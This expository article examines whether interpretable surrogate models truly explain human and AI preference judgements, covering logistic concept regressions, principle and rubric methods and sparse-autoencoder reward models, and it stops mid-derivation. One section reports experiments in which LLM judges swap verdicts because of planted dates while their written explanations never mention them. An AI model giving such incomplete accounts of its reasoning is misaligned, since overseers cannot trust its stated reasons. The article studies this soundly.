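# How reliable are explanations drawn from surrogate models of human preferences?

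## Preference judgements and the models that predict them

In a preference judgement, a person compares two responses a model has produced to the same request and picks the better one. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on these judgements to train models and rank them against each other. It therefore matters what people were reacting to, such as correct facts, clear writing, a confident tone or length. Most datasets record only which response the person picked, without the reasons.

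One way to recover the missing reasons is to train a small, readable model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the choices, and then treat its weights or rules as the explanation. If a surrogate reproduces people's choices and puts a large weight on clarity, a researcher may conclude that people reward clarity.

### Collecting the judgements

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a paid worker converses with a model, receives two possible replies and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no option for a tie. Developers then mostly discard the grades and keep only which reply was preferred. Other judgements come from ordinary users. ChatGPT has at times had users choose between two answers, and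 the public website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) collects votes between the answers of two models. In all these cases the preferred answer may still be wrong, because it is only judged better than the one alternative shown.

Some data described as human preferences never involved a side-by-side comparison. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, built surrogates for eight domains and inferred the preferences in six of them from votes: five from Reddit and one from the programming site Stack Overflow. The winning reply needed at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing one. It also had to be of similar length and appear later in the thread, so that a head start could not explain its votes. The labels in a seventh domain, the UltraFeedback dataset, came from GPT-4, an LLM. A surrogate for "human preference" on this data therefore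 mostly explains crowd voting, and in one of the eight domains it explains GPT-4's judgements.

The judgements have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a scoring model on them and then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that score well. In evaluation, votes such as Arena's are used to rank chatbots. Whatever influenced the voters affects both uses. Lambert lists several known biases, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, agreement with the user's own views, and a good opening. These biases easily pass from the data into the finished model, and developers who want to catch them need to know what influenced people's choices.

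### The logistic model

Most models of preference judgements share one piece of mathematics, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score, *r*, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three gives it 95%. The model also builds in noise, so the response with the higher score sometimes loses. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, but giving each response one score puts all responses in a single order, whereas people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

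In a typical surrogate, the score difference is a weighted sum of concept scores. A concept is a named property of a response, such as clarity or expertise, and its score measures how much more one response shows it than the other. A simple surrogate might use only these two concepts, scoring each +1 if A shows more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. In this example, the invented weights are 0.8 for clarity and 0.5 for expertise.

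| A compared with B | Score difference | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer, more expert | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 79% |
| Clearer, equally expert | 0.8 | 69% |
| Clearer, less expert | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 57% |
| Equally clear, less expert | −0.5 | 38% |

The surrogate predicts a choice by picking the response with the higher probability. A researcher explains choices by reading the surrogate's weights. A global explanation, such as "Clarity counts for more than expertise", covers the target's choices in general. A local explanation, such as "A won this comparison because it was clearer, although B was more expert", covers a single choice. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) gives the example of a model that labels texts as positive or negative, where a local explanation shows why the model labelled a particular text negative.

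### Three predictors without readable weights

Surrogates have competition. Three other kinds of model predict preference judgements, and none of them gives a dependable account of its reasons.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. It needs no preference data beyond any used in its general training, though users can add a few worked examples to the prompt. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which instructs the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, ignore the responses' order and length, write a short explanation, and then give a verdict of A, B or tie. The explanation seems to supply what the raw human data lacks, and in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) say that written feedback improves interpretability.

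There is good evidence against taking an LLM judge's explanation at face value. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six LLM judges pairs of texts with made-up dates, 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, then swapped the dates without changing the texts. On creative writing, the swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first text by 71 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. GPT-4o's rate moved by 30 points on factual questions, also without a mention. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B did better on factual questions, mentioning the dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but on creative writing those rates fell to 0% and 5%. The samples were small, at 100 pairs per condition, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not carry over to current judges, but the results show that a fluent explanation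 can omit something that changed the verdict.

A reward model is the scoring model that developers train for RLHF. They take a language model, add a small layer that converts its internal representation of a request and response into one number, and train it on preference judgements so that winners score above losers. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the logistic formula gives to the actual winner. The penalty is 0.31 if the winner leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, so the pairs that the model gets wrong have the most influence on training. To predict a choice, the model scores the two responses separately, and the response with the higher score is the predicted winner. The model gives no reasons for its scores. A score of 2.4 could reflect accuracy or bullet points, and the calculation behind it involves billions of parameters.

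A reward model is, strictly speaking, a fine-tuned LLM, but here the term has a narrower meaning. It refers to a language model that researchers train further on the same judgements as the surrogate, to see what an unreadable model can do with identical data. Calderon and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1, using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The output is a predicted winner, again without reasons, so explaining the prediction requires extra tools. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested ten language models on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. To find out what the predictions depended on, they applied SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. LIME does this by fitting a small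 linear model around a single prediction. That linear model is another surrogate, so the question of whether to believe its explanation arises again.

### Targets, accuracy and faithfulness

A surrogate imitates the choices of a target, which can be people, an LLM judge or a reward model. Calderon and colleagues fitted surrogates to twelve targets: human preference, nine LLM judges (some of them the same model with a different prompt) and two reward models. In their work GPT-4o, for instance, is both a competing predictor of people's choices and a target whose own choices need explaining. The targets in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) are LLM judges. A surrogate can also take forms other than a weighted sum of concepts. In *Learning to Explain*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) train readable models to match an LLM's classifications, and use prototype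 sentences where other researchers use concepts.

Predictive accuracy is the share of the target's unseen choices that a model predicts correctly. With two options, random guessing would average 50%. The choices have to be unseen because a flexible enough model could memorise the ones in its training data. Accuracy applies only to the target it was measured on, so a surrogate that predicts 80% of GPT-4o's choices might do far worse on people's.

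Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names what actually drives the target's choices, is much harder to measure. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) apply the idea to an LLM judge's written reasons. They define a faithful explanation as one that reflects exactly the features of the texts that determined the verdict, and a rationalised explanation as one that persuades the reader while citing features that did not cause it. They concede that nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe or control every feature of a text. Instead they test whether verdicts and explanations stay the same when an irrelevant label changes. A judge could pass that test and still give the wrong reasons, so the test is better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. Surrogates face the same difficulty. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge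 that faithful explanation requires knowledge of causes and that their method is not causal.

How much a researcher can check depends heavily on whether the target is an LLM judge or a group of people. A researcher can query an LLM judge as often as the budget allows, showing it the same pair repeatedly, reversing the order, adding a paragraph to one response or removing its citations to see whether the verdict changes. The label swap by Marioriyad and colleagues is an experiment of this kind. With people, the researcher typically has only a file of past choices and cannot ask the workers or anonymous Reddit voters who made them to vote again on a slightly longer reply. New experiments on people are possible, but each one costs money, and participants get tired and remember their earlier choices.

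People's stated reasons do not fully explain their judgements either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what participants said they valued in AI responses with the ratings they gave. Of the features studied, response length, which the survey did not cover, was the most strongly associated with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings.

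### Does poor prediction mean a poor explanation?

Calderon and colleagues measure how well their surrogate predicts before they interpret it, because if it performs poorly, "the explanations may be considered unreliable".

A surrogate with 50% accuracy has learned nothing usable about the target, and its weights are probably accidents of the training sample. Higher accuracy reduces this problem but does not remove it, because whenever the surrogate predicts wrongly, its local explanation accounts for a choice that the target did not make. One surrogate gets about 66% of the human preferences right, so its local explanation is for the wrong choice in roughly one pair in three.

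Still, the authors state this as a premise and do not test whether weaker surrogates really give worse explanations. There is a reason to doubt it. Imagine a person who chooses exactly as the table above describes, noise included. When A is clearer but less expert, she picks A 57% of the time. A surrogate with precisely her weights would always predict A on such pairs and would be right 57% of the time. Its accuracy would look dreadful and its explanation would be perfect. (The opposite failure is possible too, if a surrogate predicts well from something that merely accompanies the real cause.)

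In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, weights from the first turn of each conversation predicted which of two later responses a participant preferred in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. Judged by accuracy, those weights explain almost nothing. Yet in later turns, as in the first, length, relevance and coherence were associated with higher ratings and refusal language with lower ones. This consistency would be surprising if the first-turn associations were accidents of the sample. The pairs were also hard to predict, since both responses came from the same model and may have differed little.

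Judging that a surrogate predicts poorly also requires a baseline, and 50% is a weak one. Calderon and colleagues compare the surrogate with LLM judges, reward models and fine-tuned LLMs that predict the same choices. If all of these perform about as well as the surrogate, the shortfall may come from the choices themselves, because people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers. If one of them does much better, the choices contain a pattern that the surrogate has missed, and an explanation based on the surrogate's weights will omit it.

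## How surrogates are built and read as explanations

Calderon and colleagues' surrogate turns choices into an explanation in four stages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an LLM, proposes concepts that might matter and then scores every pair of responses on them. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the target's choices from those scores, and the researchers read the weights as reasons. Anyone can check the last two stages by calculation, but the first two depend on the LLM, whose workings nobody can read.

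### Finding and scoring the concepts

Each of the eight domains has 800 comparisons, half for finding concepts and half for fitting and testing the regression. Gemini first labels the requests by subject and task, such as "vegetarianism" or "troubleshooting". The researchers then draw 300 batches of five comparisons per domain, often matched by subject or task, and ask Gemini for ten concepts per batch that could explain why one response beat the other. Working in batches discourages concepts that fit only one pair. In early trials Gemini kept proposing the same general ideas, such as helpfulness, so the researchers chose ten of these by hand as a fixed set and, in half of the batches, told Gemini to propose other concepts.

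This produces up to 3,000 suggestions per domain, many of them the same idea in different words. A program flags suggestions that share a word stem, such as "relevance to user query" and "relevancy", and an LLM decides whether they mean the same thing. This leaves 624 concepts. Of these, 75 appear in at least four of the eight domains and count as shared. The rest belong to particular domains, including 58 for legal advice and 151 for UltraFeedback.

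It is unclear whether these concepts reflect people's reasons or only the differences Gemini finds between responses. In a preliminary run, the researchers replaced the human choices with those of another LLM, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and got mostly the same concepts. They suggest that this may be because people and the LLM often pick the same response, or because the Gemini model that proposes the concepts makes little use of the information about which response won. If the second cause is the main one, the list shows how Gemini distinguishes responses, and the human choices affect the explanation only through the regression. A long list makes this less of a problem, but a reason that Gemini never proposes cannot appear in the explanation, however much it matters to people.

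Gemini first picks out the concepts that are relevant to a request, and all others get a score of 0. The researchers tried two ways of scoring the relevant ones. In the comparison method, Gemini compares both responses on a concept and returns 1, −1 or 0, as in the earlier two-concept example. It does this twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time, and conflicting answers count as 0. In the rating method, Gemini rates each response separately from 1 to 7, and the concept score is the difference between the ratings. If response A gets a 6 for clarity and response B gets a 4, the score is 2, while the comparison method would give 1.

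### Shared weights and domain weights

The regression is the logistic model described earlier, with one addition: the weight of a concept can vary from one domain to another. For domain *d*, the weights are

$$\beta^{(d)} = b + s^{(d)}$$

Here *b* is a list of shared weights and *s* is a list of deviations for that domain. If clarity has a shared weight of 0.10 and a deviation of 0.04 in legal advice, its weight there is 0.14. A concept that belongs only to particular domains has no shared weight, so its deviation is its whole weight. For a domain the model was not trained on, the researchers use *b* alone.

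They call this a hierarchical multi-domain regression, and they find *b* and *s* by minimising the following loss:

$$\sum_{d}\left[\sum_{i}\ell\big(y_i,(b+s^{(d)})^{\top}x_i\big)+\alpha\sum_{i}\ell\big(y_i,b^{\top}x_i\big)\right]+\lambda_b\lVert b\rVert_1+\lambda_s\sum_{d}\lVert s^{(d)}\rVert_1$$

In this formula, *x* contains the concept scores for a pair of responses, and *y* is 1 if the first response was preferred and −1 if the second was. The function ℓ(*y*, *z*) = log(1 + e^(−*yz*)) is the same loss developers use to train reward models.

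The first term fits each domain's choices with that domain's full weights. The second term fits the same choices with only the shared weights, *b*. Without the second term, *b* might make sense only when combined with the deviations, which would make it useless in a new domain and misleading about general preferences. The setting α controls how much the second term counts, and the researchers set it to 1/8, one over the number of domains.

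The last two terms are L1 penalties, which grow with the sum of the weights' absolute values. They push small weights to exactly zero, which leaves a list short enough to read. Because of the penalty on *s*, a domain gets its own clarity weight only if that weight improves the fit to the domain's choices by more than the penalty it adds.

How much of clarity's effect counts as "general" depends partly on α and the penalties, because the choices alone cannot determine it. Adding 0.1 to the shared weight for clarity and subtracting 0.1 from every domain's deviation leaves the weight in each domain unchanged, along with all the full model's predictions. When the target was human preference, raising α from 0 to 1 increased the number of non-zero shared weights from 13 to 29, and making the penalty on *b* sixteen times larger cut it from 52 to 6. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation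 is sensitive to these settings, but they find that the leading concepts stay roughly the same.

That is reassuring about the concepts at the top of the list, but less so about those missing from it, because the penalty can reduce a concept's weight to zero. If responses that score high on expertise nearly always score high on accuracy too, the regression can keep expertise and drop accuracy with almost no loss in fit.

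The researchers compared the model with three simpler versions to see what each part contributes. The first has only shared weights, and the second fits a separate regression to each domain. The third, called the "dirty" model after a 2010 method for learning several tasks at once, keeps both *b* and *s* but drops the second term of the loss. For familiar domains, they trained on 2,800 comparisons and tested on 400, over 25 random splits. For new domains, they trained on seven and tested on the eighth. The table gives accuracies scored by the comparison method.

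| Model | People, familiar domains | People, new domain | Mean of 12 targets, familiar domains | Mean of 12 targets, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.5% | 62.9% | 78.4% | 77.2% |
| Shared weights only | 62.3% | 62.3% | 77.7% | 77.0% |
| Separate domains | 63.6% | – | 77.9% | – |
| "Dirty" model | 65.1% | 62.1% | 78.3% | 75.9% |

Domain deviations add 3.2 points when the target is people and only 0.5 points when it is GPT-4o. This may be because Reddit users value different things in cooking and legal answers, while an LLM judge applies much the same criteria in every domain. But the "human" labels also come from different kinds of source, which could produce the same pattern. The second term of the loss helps mainly in new domains, where the full model beats the dirty one by 1.3 points on average, compared with 0.1 points in familiar domains. The two models divide the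 weights between *b* and *s* differently, so they would lead to different accounts of what people value in general, and accuracy in familiar domains gives almost no grounds for choosing between them.

### From weights to lift

A weight of 0.14 means little to most readers, so Calderon and colleagues convert weights into lift. The lift of a concept is the relative increase in the surrogate's probability that a response wins when its score on that concept rises by one and everything else stays the same. If *z* is the weighted sum for a pair and σ is the logistic function, then

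$$\text{lift}_j=\frac{\sigma(z+\beta_j)-\sigma(z)}{\sigma(z)}\approx(1-\sigma(z))\,\beta_j$$

The approximation works because the weights are small, below 0.25 in these models. For a global explanation, the researchers average the lift over all pairs. They include every pair twice, once in each order, so the average of σ(*z*) is exactly one half, and the formula becomes very simple:

$$\text{global lift}_j\approx 50\,(b_j+s^{(d)}_j)\ \text{percent}$$

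With a shared weight of 0.10 and a domain deviation of 0.04, the global lift is 50 × 0.14 = 7%. The shared weight contributes 5 points and the deviation contributes 2. The increase is relative, so a 50% chance rises to 53.5%, not 57%.

The local lift depends on the pair. If a pair's weighted sum is 0.2, response A has a 55.0% chance of being preferred. One more point of clarity would raise that to 58.4%, a lift of 6.2% (the approximation gives 6.3%). This is smaller than the global lift of 7% because A was already ahead. One more point of clarity for B, which is behind, would give a lift of 7.7%.

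Local lift measures what would have helped a response, not what decided the comparison. Within a domain, the concept with the largest weight has the largest local lift in every pair, even when the two responses rate equally on that concept. To find what decided the comparison, one has to multiply each weight by the concept score. If A rated two points higher on clarity, clarity added 2 × 0.14 = 0.28 to the weighted sum, and if the two were equally clear, it added nothing.

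When Calderon and colleagues applied the global formula to human preferences, the leading shared concepts were depth of knowledge, confidence, expertise, clarity and authority. Accuracy and factuality were among the top concepts for GPT-4o but had zero weight for people. The researchers suggest that voters without expert knowledge are less able to check replies and reward those that sound knowledgeable. This is plausible, but the model behind these results used a penalty on shared weights of 0.25, twice the largest value tried in the tests of predictive accuracy. A heavier penalty produces more zeros, so the zero weight on accuracy is weak evidence that people ignore it. The predictive accuracy figures also come from slightly different models than the one behind these results.

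In this design, only the steps after the concept scoring are interpretable. Gemini, a black box, assigns the scores, so "clarity" in the explanation means whatever Gemini scored as clarity.

### Concepts fixed in advance

An older, simpler design skips the discovery stage. For *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose 13 concepts by hand, including helpfulness, factuality, readability, repetition and failure to consider context, and added response length. An LLM rated each response with a separate prompt for each concept. The researchers rescaled the ratings to give every concept the same average and spread, subtracted one response's ratings from the other's, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences. They did this with 20,000 comparisons sampled from each of two public datasets. Their main aim was a reward model that was harder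 for a chatbot to exploit, and readable weights were a further benefit.

The model is stable because it has only 14 weights to learn. When the researchers trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data, the two compositional models gave much more similar scores than two ordinary reward models did. The compositional models became consistent with as few as 500 comparisons. The weights of such a surrogate are therefore unlikely to depend on a few odd comparisons.

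The weights do depend on which LLM supplies the ratings. On Anthropic's dataset of comparisons, the researchers fitted the model once with ratings from GPT-3.5 and once with ratings from Flan-T5-XL, a smaller open model. These are the three largest weights in each case:

| Rank | Ratings from GPT-3.5 | Ratings from Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpfulness (0.246) | Failure to consider context (0.420) |
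| 2 | Enough detail (0.235) | Enough detail (0.244) |
| 3 | Factuality (0.187) | Factuality (0.227) |

Go and colleagues say that the order of the weights is generally consistent apart from a few concepts, and two of the top three do agree. But the top reason changed even though the people and their choices were the same, so a reader who took the top reason as the explanation would get a different one from each list.

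The name of the top concept in the right-hand column is also misleading. In the researchers' sample ratings for GPT-3.5, good answers score high on this concept and poor ones score low, so the scale apparently runs in the opposite direction to its name. The positive weight probably doesn't mean that people like responses that ignore the context. Helpfulness has another weakness as an explanation. When an LLM rates how helpful a response is, it comes close to judging which response is better overall, so learning that people prefer helpful responses adds little.

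Only the ratings come from a black box here, because researchers chose the concepts. But the regression can only weigh concepts they thought of. If people vote for jokes and humour isn't on the list, its effect will show up in the weight of a related concept or in the error term.

### Principles and rubrics

Other researchers write the explanation in ordinary sentences and use an LLM judge to turn the sentences back into choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a set of principles (the constitution) and an LLM gives feedback according to them. Findeis and colleagues start with a set of choices and look for at most *n* principles that let an LLM reproduce as many of the choices as possible.

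Their algorithm has five steps:

1. An LLM looks at one comparison at a time, is told which response won, and proposes principles that would explain the result, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. An LLM applies each remaining principle to the training pairs and reports whether it favours the first response, favours the second or is not relevant.
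5. The program drops principles that do not help or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top *n*.

Suppose a principle is relevant to 40 pairs and points to the actual winner in 28 of them. Its score is 28 − 12 = 16. This score is easy to understand, but the algorithm scores each principle separately, so "Choose the longer response" and "choose the more detailed response" could both earn high scores from the same 28 pairs. A regression would have to divide the credit between them.

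A person can read and edit the principles, but can't see how the LLM gets from them to a choice. The list has no weights, so if one principle favours short answers and another favours thorough ones, the list doesn't determine how the LLM resolves the conflict. Findeis and colleagues note that a constitution can be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and that it is not unique, so a different list might reproduce the choices equally well.

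One of their experiments shows that the accuracy of this kind of surrogate depends on the LLM as well as the principles. They reversed human choices from AlpacaEval, a dataset for comparing chatbots, so that the response people had rejected counted as the winner. Without any principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from 65 of them, it agreed with 66% of a separate test set. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance when given constitutions that GPT-4o had written from the same data.

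On the unreversed choices, GPT-4o did about as well without principles as with them. LLM developers have already trained their models on similar preferences, so an LLM can predict the choices whatever list of principles it receives. High accuracy here is therefore almost no evidence for the principles. A fairer measure of what a constitution explains is how much more accurate the same LLM is with it than without it.

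OpenAI has applied a similar idea to reward models. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method called ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. A rubric is a marking guide with categories, descriptions and usually a scoring scheme. ARGO searches for the rubric that makes an LLM judge agree as closely as possible with a reward model:

$$\min_{R}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{reward}}\,\big\|\,p_{\text{judge}}^{R}\big)\Big]$$

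Here *R* is the rubric and 𝔼 is the average over all comparisons. Each *p* is the probability that the first response beats the second, one according to the reward model and the other according to the judge following *R*. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they match. Suppose the reward model gives the first response a 90% chance of winning. A judge that gives it 60% picks the same winner, but the divergence is 0.23. If the judge gives it 85%, the divergence is only 0.01. The objective therefore favors rubrics that capture how clear-cut a comparison is as well as which response wins.

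ARGO finds such rubrics by reinforcement learning, in a loop of four steps. A language model writes a set of candidate rubrics. A separate LLM judge, which stays fixed, applies each rubric to the training comparisons, and the rubric's score depends on how closely the judge's judgments match the reward model's. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce rubrics like the high-scoring ones. Finally, feedback on what worked and what did not goes into a new version of that model's prompt, and the loop starts again.

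Sodhi and colleagues applied this method to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the ordinary users ranked relevance and concrete output, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and described such output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". The rubric for the experts gave more weight to following instructions exactly and avoiding invented facts. However, the two groups saw different requests and responses, so the differences between the rubrics reflect the material as well as the groups' tastes.

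The experts' rubrics changed over about 1,000 training steps. Early rubrics had elaborate rules that capped a response's total score if it broke some condition. Explicit weights appeared from about step 200, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After step 600, most of the rules and weights disappeared, leaving the judge to combine the categories without a set formula, and accuracy on unseen comparisons was higher than before. The researchers see this as a helpful simplification, and they may well be right. But the weights showed readers how much accuracy counted against fluency, and without them readers can't see how the judge makes that trade-off.

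ARGO also scores only the rubric as a whole. A rubric with eight categories might get its agreement from three of them, and nothing in the loop would remove the other five. Inverse Constitutional AI tests every principle separately, which gives a reader more evidence about each one.

An ARGO rubric is also a step removed from people because its target is a reward model. For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's probabilities reached about 76% accuracy, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' choices. The researchers think this is because the reward model smooths out noise in the human data. The smoother target is easier to describe, but any errors in the reward model's picture of people will appear in the rubric as if they were human preferences.

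### Features from sparse autoencoders

The designs described so far start from words supplied by a person or an LLM. Researchers can also start from the numbers inside a neural network and look for words afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent a long list of numbers with a few active features from a fixed set, and to rebuild the list from those features. Because only a few features are active at a time, each one often corresponds to something a person can name.

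In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this to seven preference datasets. They first converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder then learned to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which were active for any one pair. Its training data did not include which response won.

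The features come without names, so an LLM looks at five pairs with high values on a feature and describes what separates the two responses. Another LLM receives only this description and marks which response in each of 300 new pairs shows more of it. If its marks do not correlate significantly with the feature's actual values, the researchers discard the feature. This check is useful, but a significant correlation can be far from perfect. Movva and colleagues recommend using the descriptions as a starting point and looking at the examples behind them.

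Only then do the researchers bring in the human choices. For each feature *j* they fit a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{first response wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma x)$$

Here *z* is the value of the feature and *x* is the difference in word count, which the researchers include so that the effect of length is not attributed to the feature. An increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of winning by e^β. If β is 0.3, even odds become 1.35 to 1, or a 57% chance. The researchers also report the average change in the predicted win rate when a feature is present. On Arena, a refusal lowered it by 31 percentage points and formatting such as headings and bold type raised it by 19. The equation contains one feature at a time, so if refusals tend to be plainly formatted, each estimate will include part of the other feature's effect.

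This method can find preferences that few researchers would have thought to look for. For example, in a dataset designed to cover diverse values, an emphasis on sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. However, the method misses whatever the embeddings leave out. The researchers removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. A surrogate built this way could miss a strong preference for correct answers, and its output would not reveal the omission. The method also can't detect preferences for features that don't vary between the two responses in a pair. If both responses are always polite, for example, the data can't show whether people value politeness.

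In this design, the regression is readable but the features are only partly so, because their names are an LLM's summaries of patterns in someone else's embedding model. A similar limit applies to *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), which divides a reward model into 20 specialised parts and uses Movva and colleagues' check on descriptions. One part, for example, handles requests for advice on a personal, professional or academic challenge. From this description, a reader can learn which requests go to that part, but not what it rewards in a response.

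Other researchers put the autoencoder inside the reward model itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their version SARM and build it in two stages. They first run a large amount of web text through a Llama 3 model, record the numbers at its middle layer at the end of each sentence, and train a sparse autoencoder on them. They then discard the layers above that point, attach the part of the autoencoder that produces the features, and give every feature a single weight. The reward is the weighted sum

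$$r=\sum_i z_i w_i$$

and the researchers train the weights on preference judgements in the usual way. Afterwards GPT-4o names the features from texts that activate them.

SARM's advantage over a surrogate fitted from outside is that its weighted sum is the reward model's actual calculation, so the explanation always matches the model's arithmetic. The sum is still hard to interpret, because up to 192 of the larger version's 65,536 features can be active for a single response.

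The feature names are also less precise than they look. Zhang and colleagues report a positive weight for a feature called "ethical considerations", but one of the three texts they show for it is a stock offer to answer further questions. A feature called "derogatory and offensive" has a negative weight, and one of its texts is a mild joke about nationalities in a bar. Someone reading only the names and weights would conclude that the model rewards ethics and penalizes abuse, when it may partly be rewarding polite closing lines and penalizing jokes.

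A less visible problem is that the researchers keep training the language model's layers below the autoencoder during the second stage, while the autoencoder itself stays frozen. This can change what activates a feature, so a feature that tracked one thing in ordinary text may track another in the finished reward model. Naming the features after training, as the researchers do, helps with this, but the explanation still leaves out what happens in the layers below.

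*SparseRM* (2025) uses a smaller set of features, selecting those most closely associated with preferred or rejected responses and feeding them into a single scoring layer. For a test about truthfulness, the researchers looked up the ten most prominent features of Google's Gemma 2 9B model on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects descriptions of such features. Four of them fit the task well because they concern whether a statement is correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". The ten also include a feature for concluding or summarising statements, which has no obvious connection with truth. Its description alone isn't enough to tell whether the feature reflects a real preference, a quirk of the test or a poor label.

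## What predictive accuracy can and cannot guarantee

Every design described so far produces a list of reasons, which researchers usually support by reporting how many of the target's choices the surrogate predicts. Good prediction is decent evidence that the surrogate has captured something real about the target, but much weaker evidence that the listed reasons are the target's own, because surrogates that produce quite different lists can predict almost equally well.

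### The case for requiring accuracy

A surrogate's weights describe a person's preferences only to the extent that the two make the same choices. When the surrogate predicts the wrong choice in a pair, it is following rules that the person did not follow, or followed inconsistently. How consistent people are is a separate question, which determines the noise ceiling, the limit on how accurately any surrogate can predict their choices.

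Breiman (2001) made the classic version of this argument in *Statistical Modeling*. He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outputs, and a statistical model as a second box built to imitate it. Conclusions drawn from the model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", so they may be wrong if the imitation is poor. He tested the imitation by putting the same unseen case into both boxes and comparing the outputs. For preference judgements, the case is a pair of responses, the person choosing between them takes the place of nature, and predictive accuracy is how often the model's choice matches the person's.

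Breiman describes a study of whether a university discriminated by gender in its salaries. The researchers ran a linear regression and found a statistically significant coefficient for gender. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had shown that salaries followed a linear formula. Standard checks of fit might not have helped, because when Breiman simulated data with seven variables, they failed to reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely non-linear. Similarly, a large, statistically significant weight on clarity in a surrogate model doesn't show that the model imitates people well.

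Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish two ways an explanation can go wrong. The model can poorly approximate the relationships in the data, which is low predictive accuracy, or the interpretation can fail to capture what the model has learned, which is low descriptive accuracy. A weighted sum of concept scores has very high descriptive accuracy, because a reader can see the whole calculation from scores to prediction. Most of the remaining risk is therefore that the surrogate poorly approximates human preferences.

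Murdoch and colleagues set no minimum accuracy. They say that interpretations of a less accurate model may still be useful, but that outside checks, such as an additional experiment, then become especially important. They also warn against relying on average accuracy. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) takes up this point and calls for several measures of accuracy. A surrogate with 66% accuracy overall might be 75% accurate on cooking questions and 57% accurate on legal ones, and its explanations of legal preferences would then deserve much less trust than its explanations of cooking preferences.

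Some experimental evidence supports a link between accuracy and good explanations. In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) used 25 public datasets with two possible outcomes. They lowered the models' accuracy by training them on smaller and smaller shares of the data, and repeated each step on 200 resampled versions. They measured how often the models' top three features matched and how similar their longer rankings were. On average, both measures rose with accuracy.

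I would not put much weight on this result for preference surrogates, though.

Liu and Udell lowered accuracy by removing data, and small samples make rankings unstable in any case. A preference surrogate, by contrast, can have low accuracy even with plenty of data if people are inconsistent. The top-three measure also gives a perfect score to a method that returns the same wrong top three every time. Liu and Udell treat the measure only as an upper bound on the chance of finding the true ranking.

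### Two concepts that usually agree

Predictive accuracy can reveal little about a person's reasons. Suppose a person cares about expertise and ignores confidence. Scores for both concepts are normally distributed around zero with a correlation of 0.9, so responses that show more expertise usually sound more confident too. The person picks the response with more expertise 66% of the time, however large the difference in expertise is.

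A surrogate that uses only confidence will often pick the same response as one that uses only expertise. For two normally distributed scores with correlation *r*, the probability that they favour the same response is

$$a = 1-\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

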